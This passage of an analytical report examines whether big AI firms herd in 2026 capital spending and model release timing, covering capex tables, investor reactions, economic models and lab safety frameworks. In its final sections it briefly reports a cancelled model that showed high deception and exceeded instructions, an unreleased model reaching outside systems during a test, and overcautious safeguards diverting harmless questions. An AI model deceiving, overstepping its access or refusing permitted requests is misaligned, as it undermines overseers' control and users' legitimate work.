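The larger difficulty is that most of IBM's 2,000 respondents buy AI rather than build it. Yu and colleagues found that in 2025 only 21% of the largest US companies had put AI into production or built it deeply into their operations, and 18% did not mention using it at all. For a company that buys AI, falling behind means adopting a software tool a year late, a far smaller decision than ordering a data centre. Even if the heads of the five biggest builders were all among the respondents, their answers could have moved the result by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

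## Capital spending announcements: imitation or a common response

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft update their capex guidance every quarter, usually within days of each other. These forecasts are the fullest public evidence on whether AI executives copy one another. In 2026 all four companies planned record spending and defended it in similar language. Executives' fear of looking slow could explain this, but so could a shortage of computing power that they all saw.

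### What the four companies planned and spent

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' capex guidance for 2026. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
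| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The January figure in Microsoft's row is Fitzgerald's estimate. In April, Microsoft (2026) forecast about $190 billion, of which it attributed about $25 billion to higher component prices. In July it lowered the forecast to about $175 billion, although it told investors that its investment plans for the year had not changed. The figure fell because the company had started to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. Accountants treat a lease that covers most of a building's useful life as a purchase, which counts as capex, so fewer leases qualify when the assumed life is longer. If Microsoft's figure had stayed at $190 billion, the July total would have been $735–760 billion.

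By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Older figures are consistent with this. Kahn (2025), in *AI bubble talk grips the market. The C-suite?*, gave a total of $78.2 billion for Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet in the third quarter of 2025. The same three spent about $131.5 billion a year later, a rise of 68%, and Amazon more than doubled its spending. The totals depend a little on how leases are counted, and Fitzgerald includes some of them. 罗 (2026), in the Chinese report *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*, put Microsoft's cash spending in the quarter at $39.4 billion, or $45.2 billion with leases.

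All this building has cut the companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) by 70% over the year to September, to about $62 billion. They still expect to spend more in 2027. Amazon said "meaningfully more" and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely.

### Who moved first

Between January and July, Amazon raised its plan by 10%, Alphabet by 11% and Meta by 10%, measured from the middle of each range. Such similar increases could come from executives copying one another or from companies paying the same suppliers. Higher component prices alone raised Microsoft's plan by 15%, adding $25 billion to about $165 billion. If the other three faced similar price increases, they could have raised their budgets by 10% without ordering any more machines.

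The order of the announcements is weak evidence of who followed whom, because the reporting calendar largely fixes it. An analyst on Microsoft's April call mentioned that Google and Amazon were reporting the same evening, so none of the three could have adjusted its guidance to the others' new figures. In October, Meta reported a week before Alphabet and Microsoft, and Amazon reported a day after them. A company that wanted to match a rival's new figure would usually have to wait three months to announce its own. Executives may also hear of rivals' plans before they are announced, from the suppliers and builders they share.

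Amazon had the largest plan throughout the year. Alphabet and Amazon each added $20 billion by July, and after that only Meta raised its guidance, by lifting the bottom of its range. Only Microsoft cut its plan, in October, from about $175 billion to about $170 billion.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, gave a reason unrelated to demand. She said that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, and added, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that some contracts for AI chip capacity had slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expected its spending to grow faster (*部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026).

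The figures fit her account. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported that Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion of capex for the quarter and spent $45.2 billion. The shortfall is roughly the amount it cut from its capex for the year. An executive who privately doubted the boom might welcome a supplier's delay as an excuse to spend less, but would probably not promise to catch up a few months later.

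### What executives say about the risk

Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that for Alphabet "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought "the risk is higher on the other side". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2026 that an AI feature in Excel had hardly worked until a better model arrived, and that "you have to be ready for those opportunities". Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, argued on a call in October 2026 that the company had to invest to keep its lead, according to 鲍's Chinese account, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

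These remarks may reflect fear of being left behind, but they would also make sense if too little capacity costs a company more than too much. Suppose a company loses only 30 if it builds too much, because it can use some of the surplus later, but forgoes 100 if it builds too little in a boom. Building is then the better choice whenever the chance of a boom is above 23%, so even an executive who puts that chance at only 30% should build.

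An executive who cared only about reputation would make the same decision at most odds of a boom. In the earlier example, matching a rival's building programme instead of holding back improved the executive's reputation by 0.52 in a boom and reduced it by 0.07 otherwise, so such an executive would build whenever the chance of a boom was above 12%. The two motives lead to different choices only if the executive puts that chance between 12% and 23%, and outsiders don't know what odds any chief executive has in mind.

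Outsiders can partly check Pichai's reason, which was that surplus infrastructure would remain useful for a long time and that Alphabet could use it elsewhere in its business. Buildings do remain useful for a long time, but the machines in them have shorter lives. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If demand arrived three years late, the servers would have used up half their life. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending also goes on short-lived equipment.

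Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $1.08 trillion of spending commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Most are agreed purchases, and the rest are mainly leases that have not yet begun. A company loses more from disappointing demand when it has committed to buy more, so Pichai's comparison of the two risks is less lopsided than it was in 2024, though he may still be right.

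Some of the statements concern customers more than rivals. Directions on Microsoft (2025) quoted Hood in October 2025 as saying, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." She was describing a shortage of capacity for Microsoft's customers, although out of context the remark sounds like an admission of herding.

Nadella has openly criticised how other companies grow. In October 2025 he told analysts that Microsoft would walk away from business that was too concentrated (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). A year later he more bluntly dismissed growth that comes from "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" as "not a business" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). His criticism could be anti-herding, but he may equally well have meant it as business advice, and Microsoft was still spending about $170 billion that year.

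### How investors reacted

In October 2025, Alphabet's shares rose after its results. Meta's fell 9% in early trading after it said capital spending in 2026 would exceed the $70–72 billion for 2025. Microsoft's also slipped after it said its capital spending would grow more than analysts had expected. Kahn's explanation was that investors would support spending only where they could see revenue coming from it, and Meta's plans to build "super-intelligence" promised little of it soon.

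The reactions in October 2026 are harder to read, because most of the companies had other important news on the same day.

| Company | Shares | News about spending | Other news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Fell almost 13% the next day | Guidance unchanged | Revenue and earnings below forecasts, slower growth in search |
| Microsoft | Rose about 4% in late trading | Guidance cut by $5 billion | Revenue and earnings above forecasts, faster cloud growth |
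| Amazon | Fell about 7% in late trading | Guidance unchanged | Revenue and earnings below forecasts, cautious outlook for the holidays |
| Meta | Fell | Bottom of the range raised by $5 billion | Quarterly free cash flow turned negative |

Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet lost about $500 billion in value on the worst trading day in its history. Alphabet had kept its guidance, and its quarterly capex of $51.4 billion was below the $55.8 billion that analysts had expected, so investors can't have been reacting to unexpectedly high spending. Revenue of $127.6 billion was slightly below the forecast of $128.2 billion, and search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected about 15%.

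Alphabet's earnings per share were $2.12 against forecasts of about $3, but much of that gap was unrelated to AI demand or data centres. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), the company lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in other companies, after gaining $10.73 billion on them a year earlier. Its operating income rose by 30%.

Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, put more weight on Amazon's spending, which had helped turn its free cash flow from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion over the year. But Amazon also missed advertising forecasts, and Microsoft's shares may have risen because of its restraint or because of its good results. One day of trading, with several pieces of news for each company, is not enough to tell how much investors disliked the spending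 itself.

### Choosing what investors already favour

Investors' opinions could make companies behave alike even if their executives ignored one another. Adam Brandenburger and Ben Polak explain how in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (1996). In their model, a manager knows more than investors about which of two decisions is better and wants to maximize the current share price. Investors see the decision but not the information behind it.

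Suppose investors think there is a 60% chance that a big building programme is the right choice and a 40% chance that holding back is. The right choice makes the company worth 100 and the wrong one makes it worth nothing. The chief executive has private evidence that is right 70% of the time.

If investors expect the executive to follow this evidence, they value the company at 78 when it builds and 61 when it holds back, because the evidence is equally reliable either way but building also agrees with what they already thought. An executive whose evidence is against building knows that building has only a 39% chance of being right, but builds anyway because the announcement would lift the share price to 78.

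Investors can work this out, so they discount the decision to build until the share price is the same whether or not the company builds. Here that price is 61, which is reached when executives with evidence against building go ahead anyway about 91% of the time. If executives had followed their evidence, the company would have been worth 70 on average. It is now worth 61, only slightly more than the 60 it would be worth if the executive had no private evidence.

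In this model, nobody doubts the manager's ability, and the effect doesn't depend on copying a rival. Several companies with the same investors would all build because those investors favoured building. The effect disappears if the manager cares only about the company's eventual value, so it should be weaker for a founder who never intends to sell than for an executive who will soon sell shares.

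The record since 2025 doesn't fit the model well. Investors sold Meta's shares in October 2025 because it planned to spend more, but it then announced a 2026 budget of $115–135 billion, at least 60% above the year before. Zuckerberg can ignore investors because he controls the votes. Microsoft's leaders cannot, yet they forecast $190 billion in spending after their company's shares had also slipped.

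Investors might still favour the spending overall and object only to its timing or size. The October 2026 reactions can't have had a visible effect yet, because most of the companies won't update their spending plans until early 2027. If Amazon's and Alphabet's leaders then trim their plans while orders are still growing, the model will look more plausible.

### Five explanations compared

Each explanation predicts that the four companies' spending will rise together, but their predictions differ if only one part of the situation changes.

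| Explanation | Why the executive spends when rivals do | An observation that would set it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputational herding | Being wrong alone does more harm to the executive's standing | The executive matches rivals wherever outsiders can compare them, even if investors object, and ignores rivals where nobody can compare |
| Information cascade | Rivals seem to know something | The executive stops copying a rival after seeing its internal forecasts and finding them weak |
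| Strategic complementarity | A rival's capacity raises the return on the company's own | A rival expands only because it alone received a tax break, and the company still builds more |
| Pleasing investors | The share price rewards the choice investors already favour | The company changes its plans when investors' opinions change, though its orders and its rivals' plans have not |
| Shared evidence of demand | Every company sees the same customers | Each company's own orders predict its spending, and rivals' plans add nothing to the prediction |

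The tax break separates complementarity from the two kinds of herding. A rival that builds to claim it reveals nothing about future demand, and outsiders would have little reason to think less of an executive who did not follow. But the rival would still have more computing power to sell or to train models with, which gives its competitors a commercial reason to respond.

Executives who wanted to look as committed as their rivals would want their headline spending to be large, but Microsoft and Meta have both made choices that lower theirs. Microsoft made an accounting change that cut its figure by $15 billion. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will lease the buildings when they are ready, so most of the cost stays out of its capex for now. These choices look more like attempts to reassure nervous investors than to impress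 anyone with high spending, although leasing also saves cash at the start, which is reason enough to do it.

More than one explanation can be true. An executive might build mainly because customers are waiting, add a little because a rival seems confident, and avoid cutting the total for fear of looking weak. Even with complete records, economists would find it hard to say how many billions of dollars each motive accounted for.

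### Orders from customers

The evidence of demand is strong. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, grew 39.3% to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48%, up from 43% the quarter before. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion. Jassy said customers were taking Amazon's capacity almost as fast as it could install the chips.

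Companies also report signed orders that they have not yet delivered. Amazon's backlog of cloud orders was $578 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Microsoft's was $677 billion, up 73%, according to its October results, *FY27 Q1*. Orders on this scale give executives a strong reason to build, whatever their rivals do.

Spending has grown faster than sales, however. The three cloud businesses' combined quarterly revenue rose by about 56% in a year, while their parent companies' capex rose by about 85%. Microsoft's backlog was also flat from July to October and below analysts' forecasts. This doesn't prove that the companies are building too much, because a data centre earns nothing until it opens, and they also use data centres for their own products and research. But executives are betting on growth that hasn't happened yet. Jassy openly predicts growth of around 40% in both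 2027 and 2028.

A more serious difficulty is that some of the customers are AI laboratories. In July, Microsoft's backlog was 84% larger than a year earlier with OpenAI's orders included, and 25% larger without them. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed these contracts, also watch their rivals and worry about falling behind. If they herd, the cloud companies record the resulting orders as demand, and a cloud executive could then respond sensibly to orders that partly reflect imitation among the laboratories.

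How much this matters depends on the share of such customers. Microsoft said nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier laboratories. The laboratories account for a larger share of the growth in long-term orders, which justify new buildings.

Customers' signed orders explain much less of Meta's spending than that of the other three companies, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has no cloud business on their scale. Meta says that Muse, its AI product, needs a lot of computing power to run, and it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Outsiders therefore find Meta's spending the hardest to justify from orders, but its chief executive is the only one of the four who has no reason to fear dismissal by a board. The other three companies have hired chief executives, who have more reason to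 worry about their careers, but they also have better commercial evidence for their spending. Neither case gives much direct support to the idea that fear of dismissal drives the spending.

### The reflection problem

Most attempts to find herding in spending totals fail because similar behaviour alone can't show whether the members of a group influence one another or, as in spurious herding, respond to the same news. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), because it resembles trying to tell whether a person's image in a mirror causes the person's movements or follows them.

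A small model makes the difficulty exact. Two companies each raise their spending in response to demand, and also in response to each other:

rise in one company's spending = b × rise in the other's spending + d

Here d is the effect of shared news about demand, and b is how strongly the companies influence each other. At b = 0 they ignore each other. If both respond in the same way, each company's spending rises by d/(1 − b).

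Suppose both companies raise their spending by $10 billion. This would happen if they ignored each other and the news alone led each to spend $10 billion more. It would also happen if b were 0.5 and the news alone accounted for $5 billion of each increase, or if b were 0.8 and the news alone accounted for only $2 billion. In the last case four-fifths of the increase comes from mutual influence, but the published figures are the same in all three cases. More years of the same kind of data wouldn't help, because every year has the same ambiguity.

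To estimate b, economists need an event that affects one company directly and the other only through the first. Suppose something unrelated to demand adds $10 billion to the first company's spending. If b is 0.5, the rival's spending eventually rises by $6.7 billion, and the first company's rises by $13.3 billion because it responds in turn to its rival. Dividing the rival's increase by the first company's gives b.

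Late suppliers changed Microsoft's spending for reasons unrelated to demand, and Amazon and Alphabet left their guidance alone. This does not show that Amazon and Alphabet weren't herding, because even companies strongly inclined to herd would not have reacted. The change was under 3% of Microsoft's budget, the three companies reported within a day of each other, and everyone knew that Microsoft meant to spend the money later.

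Even a good estimate of b would show only that one company's spending influences another's, not why, because reputation, cascades and strategic complementarity would all make b positive.

### Studies that separate influence from coincidence

In *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2014), Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard found that a company's investment was about 5.9% higher when its competitors' share prices were one standard deviation higher. The link was stronger where the company's own share price carried less information, as one would expect if managers were looking to competitors' prices for clues about their market.

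This result alone is open to the reflection problem, since good news for an industry raises both share prices and investment. The two economists, with Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray, found a way around it in *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2019). When customers withdraw a lot of money from an investment fund, the fund has to sell shares quickly, which can push down the prices of companies it holds even if their businesses are doing well. The paper found that companies cut their own investment when their competitors' share prices fell for this reason, apparently because managers mistook these falls for bad news.

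That is good evidence that executives can follow misleading signals from their competitors. The effect appeared even in companies without serious conflicts between managers and shareholders, which favours learning over reputation as the reason. However, the evidence concerns reactions to competitors' share prices, whereas an AI executive copying a rival's budget is reacting to a decision.

Maria Cecilia Bustamante and Frésard studied investment decisions directly in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2021). They relied on the partial overlap between markets. If company A competes with B, and B competes with C, but A and C sell to different customers, then something that changes C's investment can affect A's only through B. Using such chains, they found that companies invest more when their competitors do. The effect was stronger in markets with few competitors, as in AI.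 It was also stronger for smaller companies with poorer information, unlike Amazon or Microsoft. Bustamante and Frésard again thought the most likely reason was that managers treat competitors' investments as information.

An experiment avoids the problem more directly, because the researchers decide at random who receives the news. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran one with about 3,000 Italian companies through a Bank of Italy survey. They asked each company what share of its competitors used AI or robots. They then told a random half the true figures for companies of similar size in the same industry, and asked all the companies about their plans for 2027. Any difference in plans between the two halves, beyond chance, had to come from the information.

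On average, the companies underestimated their competitors' adoption by 24.6 percentage points. Those that learned the actual figure raised their expectations of what competitors would do, and more of them planned to adopt robots. Their plans for AI did not change significantly.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, a summary of the study, gives several possible reasons. About half the companies already planned to use AI, which left less room for an increase. Robots also have a long record in Italian manufacturing, so a competitor's decision to use them means more than one to try AI. Cullen and colleagues think some companies feared falling behind and others took competitors' choices as a sign that the technology was profitable, but they could not fully separate the two motives. They also did not check whether the companies carried out their plans, as UCLA Anderson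 Review pointed out.

The result is weak evidence against the herding theory of AI spending by the largest technology companies, but the comparison is loose. The Italian companies were deciding whether to use a technology, often with little idea of what competitors were doing. The leaders of Amazon and Alphabet already know each other's budgets from public announcements, so a researcher's figures would not be news to them. They are also deciding how much to build, and a rival that builds more may take their customers.

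### Four companies and a few years

Researchers could apply the same methods to the AI companies, but they have too few decisions to work with. Four companies setting one budget a year from 2023 to 2026 make only 16 decisions. With a sample that small, the correlation between a company's spending and its rivals' has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the true correlation has to be about 0.65 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The real thresholds are higher, because these figures assume that the 16 decisions are independent, but a company's budget in one year depends heavily on its budget the year before.

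Quarterly figures add data points but little information, because any two steadily rising series are closely correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Researchers could remove the shared upward trend, but that trend is what they want to explain.

It is also hard to test for career concerns by comparing the companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is the only one of the four chief executives whom nobody can dismiss, but Meta also sells a different product to different customers. If its spending differs from that of the other three, either difference could be the reason.

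The data also all come from a boom, while the theories differ most in what they predict for a bust. In a bust, boards would have to decide whether to forgive executives who overbuilt along with their competitors, and executives who had been cautious while their competitors were not would find out whether being right had helped their reputations. None of the four companies has had to write off a large part of its AI spending since 2023, so nobody has yet seen how a board would respond.

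## Release timing under pressure from rivals

Outsiders can judge a new model far sooner than they can judge a data centre. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and its announcement already compared the model with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI claimed that its model scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost.

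Release dates are also easier to change than budgets. An executive can usually delay a release by a few weeks without breaking a contract, and few people outside the company will know that a finished model exists. Most outsiders see only that rivals have released something and this laboratory hasn't. A leader worried about reputation can therefore change a release date more easily than a budget in response, but outsiders will find it harder to detect that motive.

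### A worked example of waiting

The figures in this example are invented to show how the motives combine. A laboratory has a finished model, and a rival has just released one. Four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 4%. Such a fault would cost the company $1 billion, so waiting saves it $60 million on average. But waiting also loses it $40 million, because some customers will sign with the rival, so on average the company is $20 million better off if it waits.

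The executive also has to consider what outsiders will infer if the laboratory doesn't release a model. Suppose they start with even odds that the laboratory has kept up with its rival. A laboratory that has kept up releases a model in a given season 80% of the time, and otherwise holds back for testing. One that has fallen behind releases a model only 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a release raises the estimated probability that the laboratory has kept up to 0.67, while no release lowers it to 0.25. If this estimate is the executive's reputation, and the executive would let the company lose $1 million to avoid each fall of 0.01, the executive would let it lose up to $42 million to release a model rather than hold back.

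| Effect of waiting four weeks | Value ($ million) | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer faults | +60 | +60 |
| Customers lost to the rival | −40 | +20 |
| Executive's reputation 0.42 lower | −42 | −22 |

The executive would wait based on the first two considerations alone, but releases once the third is added. Anyone willing to sacrifice more than about $480,000 of the company's money per 0.01 of reputation would also release.

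A fault would also hurt the executive's reputation, but this hardly changes the result. Even if a fault reduced that reputation from 0.67 to zero, the extra 6% chance of one would lower it by only 0.04 on average, about a tenth of the loss from silence, which outsiders notice immediately.

Each leading laboratory that hurries a release also makes waiting more damaging for the others, because silence becomes stronger evidence of weakness. If laboratories that have kept up hold back only 5% of the time, silence lowers the estimate to 0.08, and a release raises it to 0.70.

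In this example, the executive would wait despite the damage to reputation if a fault cost $2 billion instead of $1 billion, so the reputational motive matters only when the other considerations are fairly evenly balanced. Part of the third row may also belong in the second, because a laboratory that looks slow can lose researchers and investors as well as customers.

### Google announces Bard

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had similar technology but had not offered it to the public as a chatbot. At a staff meeting that December, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so Google had to move more cautiously.

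Google was in a hurry when Pichai announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. One of Google's promotional examples contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, when the press reported the mistake. Employees complained on an internal message board that the announcement was rushed. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said a few days later that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready to be a product.

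Google had brought forward the announcement of Bard more than its release, and the public could not use it until 21 March. But Bloomberg reported in April that some Google staff had judged Bard unready in a risk assessment and that their manager had overruled them. The manager disputed parts of that account.

Google's is the clearest of the three cases of a company responding to a rival. Pichai said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. Concern for their reputation made Google's leaders hold back before ChatGPT appeared and hurry afterward, because not having released a chatbot looked like weakness only once a rival had a popular one. But search advertising was Google's main source of income, so an owner with no personal reputation to protect might have hurried too.

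### OpenAI's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and many reviewers rated it above OpenAI's models. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay work on advertising and several other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. It had released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5.

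According to press reports, some employees asked for more time to improve the model, and executives refused. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had brought more resources to ChatGPT but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. She said the model had been in development for many months.

Both accounts could be true. Nobody trains a frontier model in ten days, so GPT-5.2 was already in development before the code red, but the code red may well have affected the release date. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which is different from wanting to check it for dangers, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI cut safety testing.

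Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI at the time, so under the herding model, reputation should have mattered more to him than to a founder with a large stake in the company. But ChatGPT's users could easily switch to Gemini, which was reason enough to release quickly.

### The releases of November 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay that said, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman supported it.

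A week later, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's lead among business customers. One person said the company was evaluating the next model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic declined to comment.

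Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, together with Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) called them the company's answer to GPT-6 Astra and said Anthropic needed to speed up its revenue growth before selling shares. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth by its standards.

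The sources thus describe a deliberate response that concerned the company's customers and investors, and none of them mentioned Amodei's own standing. The release also did not strictly contradict his essay, since he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would not slow down alone.

OpenAI's model was probably ready before Anthropic acted, although its release eight days later looks like a reply. On 2 November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) reported that OpenAI was quietly testing GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its coding tool, where the model accounted for about a fifth of one user's calls. The article gave the wrong version number for Anthropic's upcoming models, so it isn't fully reliable. OpenAI had also cancelled an upgrade planned for October, so a replacement was due.

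Prices are better evidence of a response, because a company can change them quickly. In June, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic then charged $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. But competing sellers often match prices, whether or not their executives are concerned about their reputations.

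### How often dates coincide by chance

OpenAI's two Astra releases were 75 days apart. Anthropic released two successors to Fable 5 in the 153 days after its launch, an average of one every 76 days. If four companies each released a leading model every 75 days on independent schedules, a given pair would release within eight days of each other in 21% of cycles, and at least one pair among the four would do so in 81%.

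Two launches in the same fortnight are therefore poor evidence of imitation. A company's departure from its usual release schedule, such as OpenAI's in December 2025, is more informative. Such departures are now harder to spot, however, because OpenAI releases models so often. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, noted that OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two more models, Sol and Luna, in the same month.

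### Whether testing became shorter

In 2025, The Decoder cited reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which was tested for about six months before its release in March 2023. Testers said they had days for work that once took months. People who knew the process blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors, which makes their account the most direct evidence that rivalry reduced testing.

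OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks, so less time doesn't necessarily mean fewer checks. But they find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for, and unfamiliar faults may take longer to appear.

Anthropic saved time when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 by setting its safeguards to be overcautious. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did this "to release the model both safely and quickly". The safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they sent some harmless questions to an older model, which caused users some inconvenience. The company promised to refine the safeguards later.

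### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Laboratories publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its framework: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It would make the change only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

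Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a test, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

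Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", but it allowed lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the version introduced in 2026, Anthropic can proceed even if it reports that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high.

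The latest version found of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose the risk.

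That argument can be sound, because if anyone can already use a rival's equally dangerous model, one more adds less danger than the first did. But such clauses also let executives share the blame before anything has gone wrong, because they can point to a rival and to a rule that allowed for it. Both companies attach conditions. OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was adjusting its standards, and Amodei would need other people's approval. A rival's better model would not be enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, so the clause would not have excused a hurried release during the code red.

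In ordinary cases, people whose reputations are at stake still make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out the cost of a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch. This would make the commercial loss from waiting easier to bear, but it wouldn't help an executive who feared looking slow.

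### Models held back

Laboratories have nevertheless held back models that they could have sold. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to only about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The company said it set such limits because people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the general public. Organisations still have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

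OpenAI went further in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would exceed its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). In cancelling it, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

These decisions show that fear of looking slow doesn't always lead a company to release a model. But neither company was risking much damage to its reputation. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, so nobody could take the fact that it wasn't on sale as a sign that the company had nothing. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, to a strong response. In the worked example, the executive waits if outsiders already know that the laboratory has kept up, because waiting then does no damage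 to reputation.

Holding back would be a harder test for a laboratory that seemed to be behind. Google in late 2022 is the nearest case, and it announced its chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT appeared.

Companies sometimes held back out of public view, which makes it less likely that they were seeking credit. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to protect it against theft, and the delay became more widely known through its share prospectus (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

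### Restraint as a reputation

Holding back a model can improve a laboratory's reputation only if a weaker laboratory can't easily do the same. Any company could say that its best model was too dangerous to release, but Anthropic's statement was more believable because the organisations using Mythos Preview could have contradicted it. The limited release also brought attention, and *Behold Mythos!* describes months of headlines about the model's abilities before the public could use any version of it. An executive who holds back a model this way gets credit for caution and some of the credit for being ahead, much as anti-herding managers hope to look able by acting differently from their peers.

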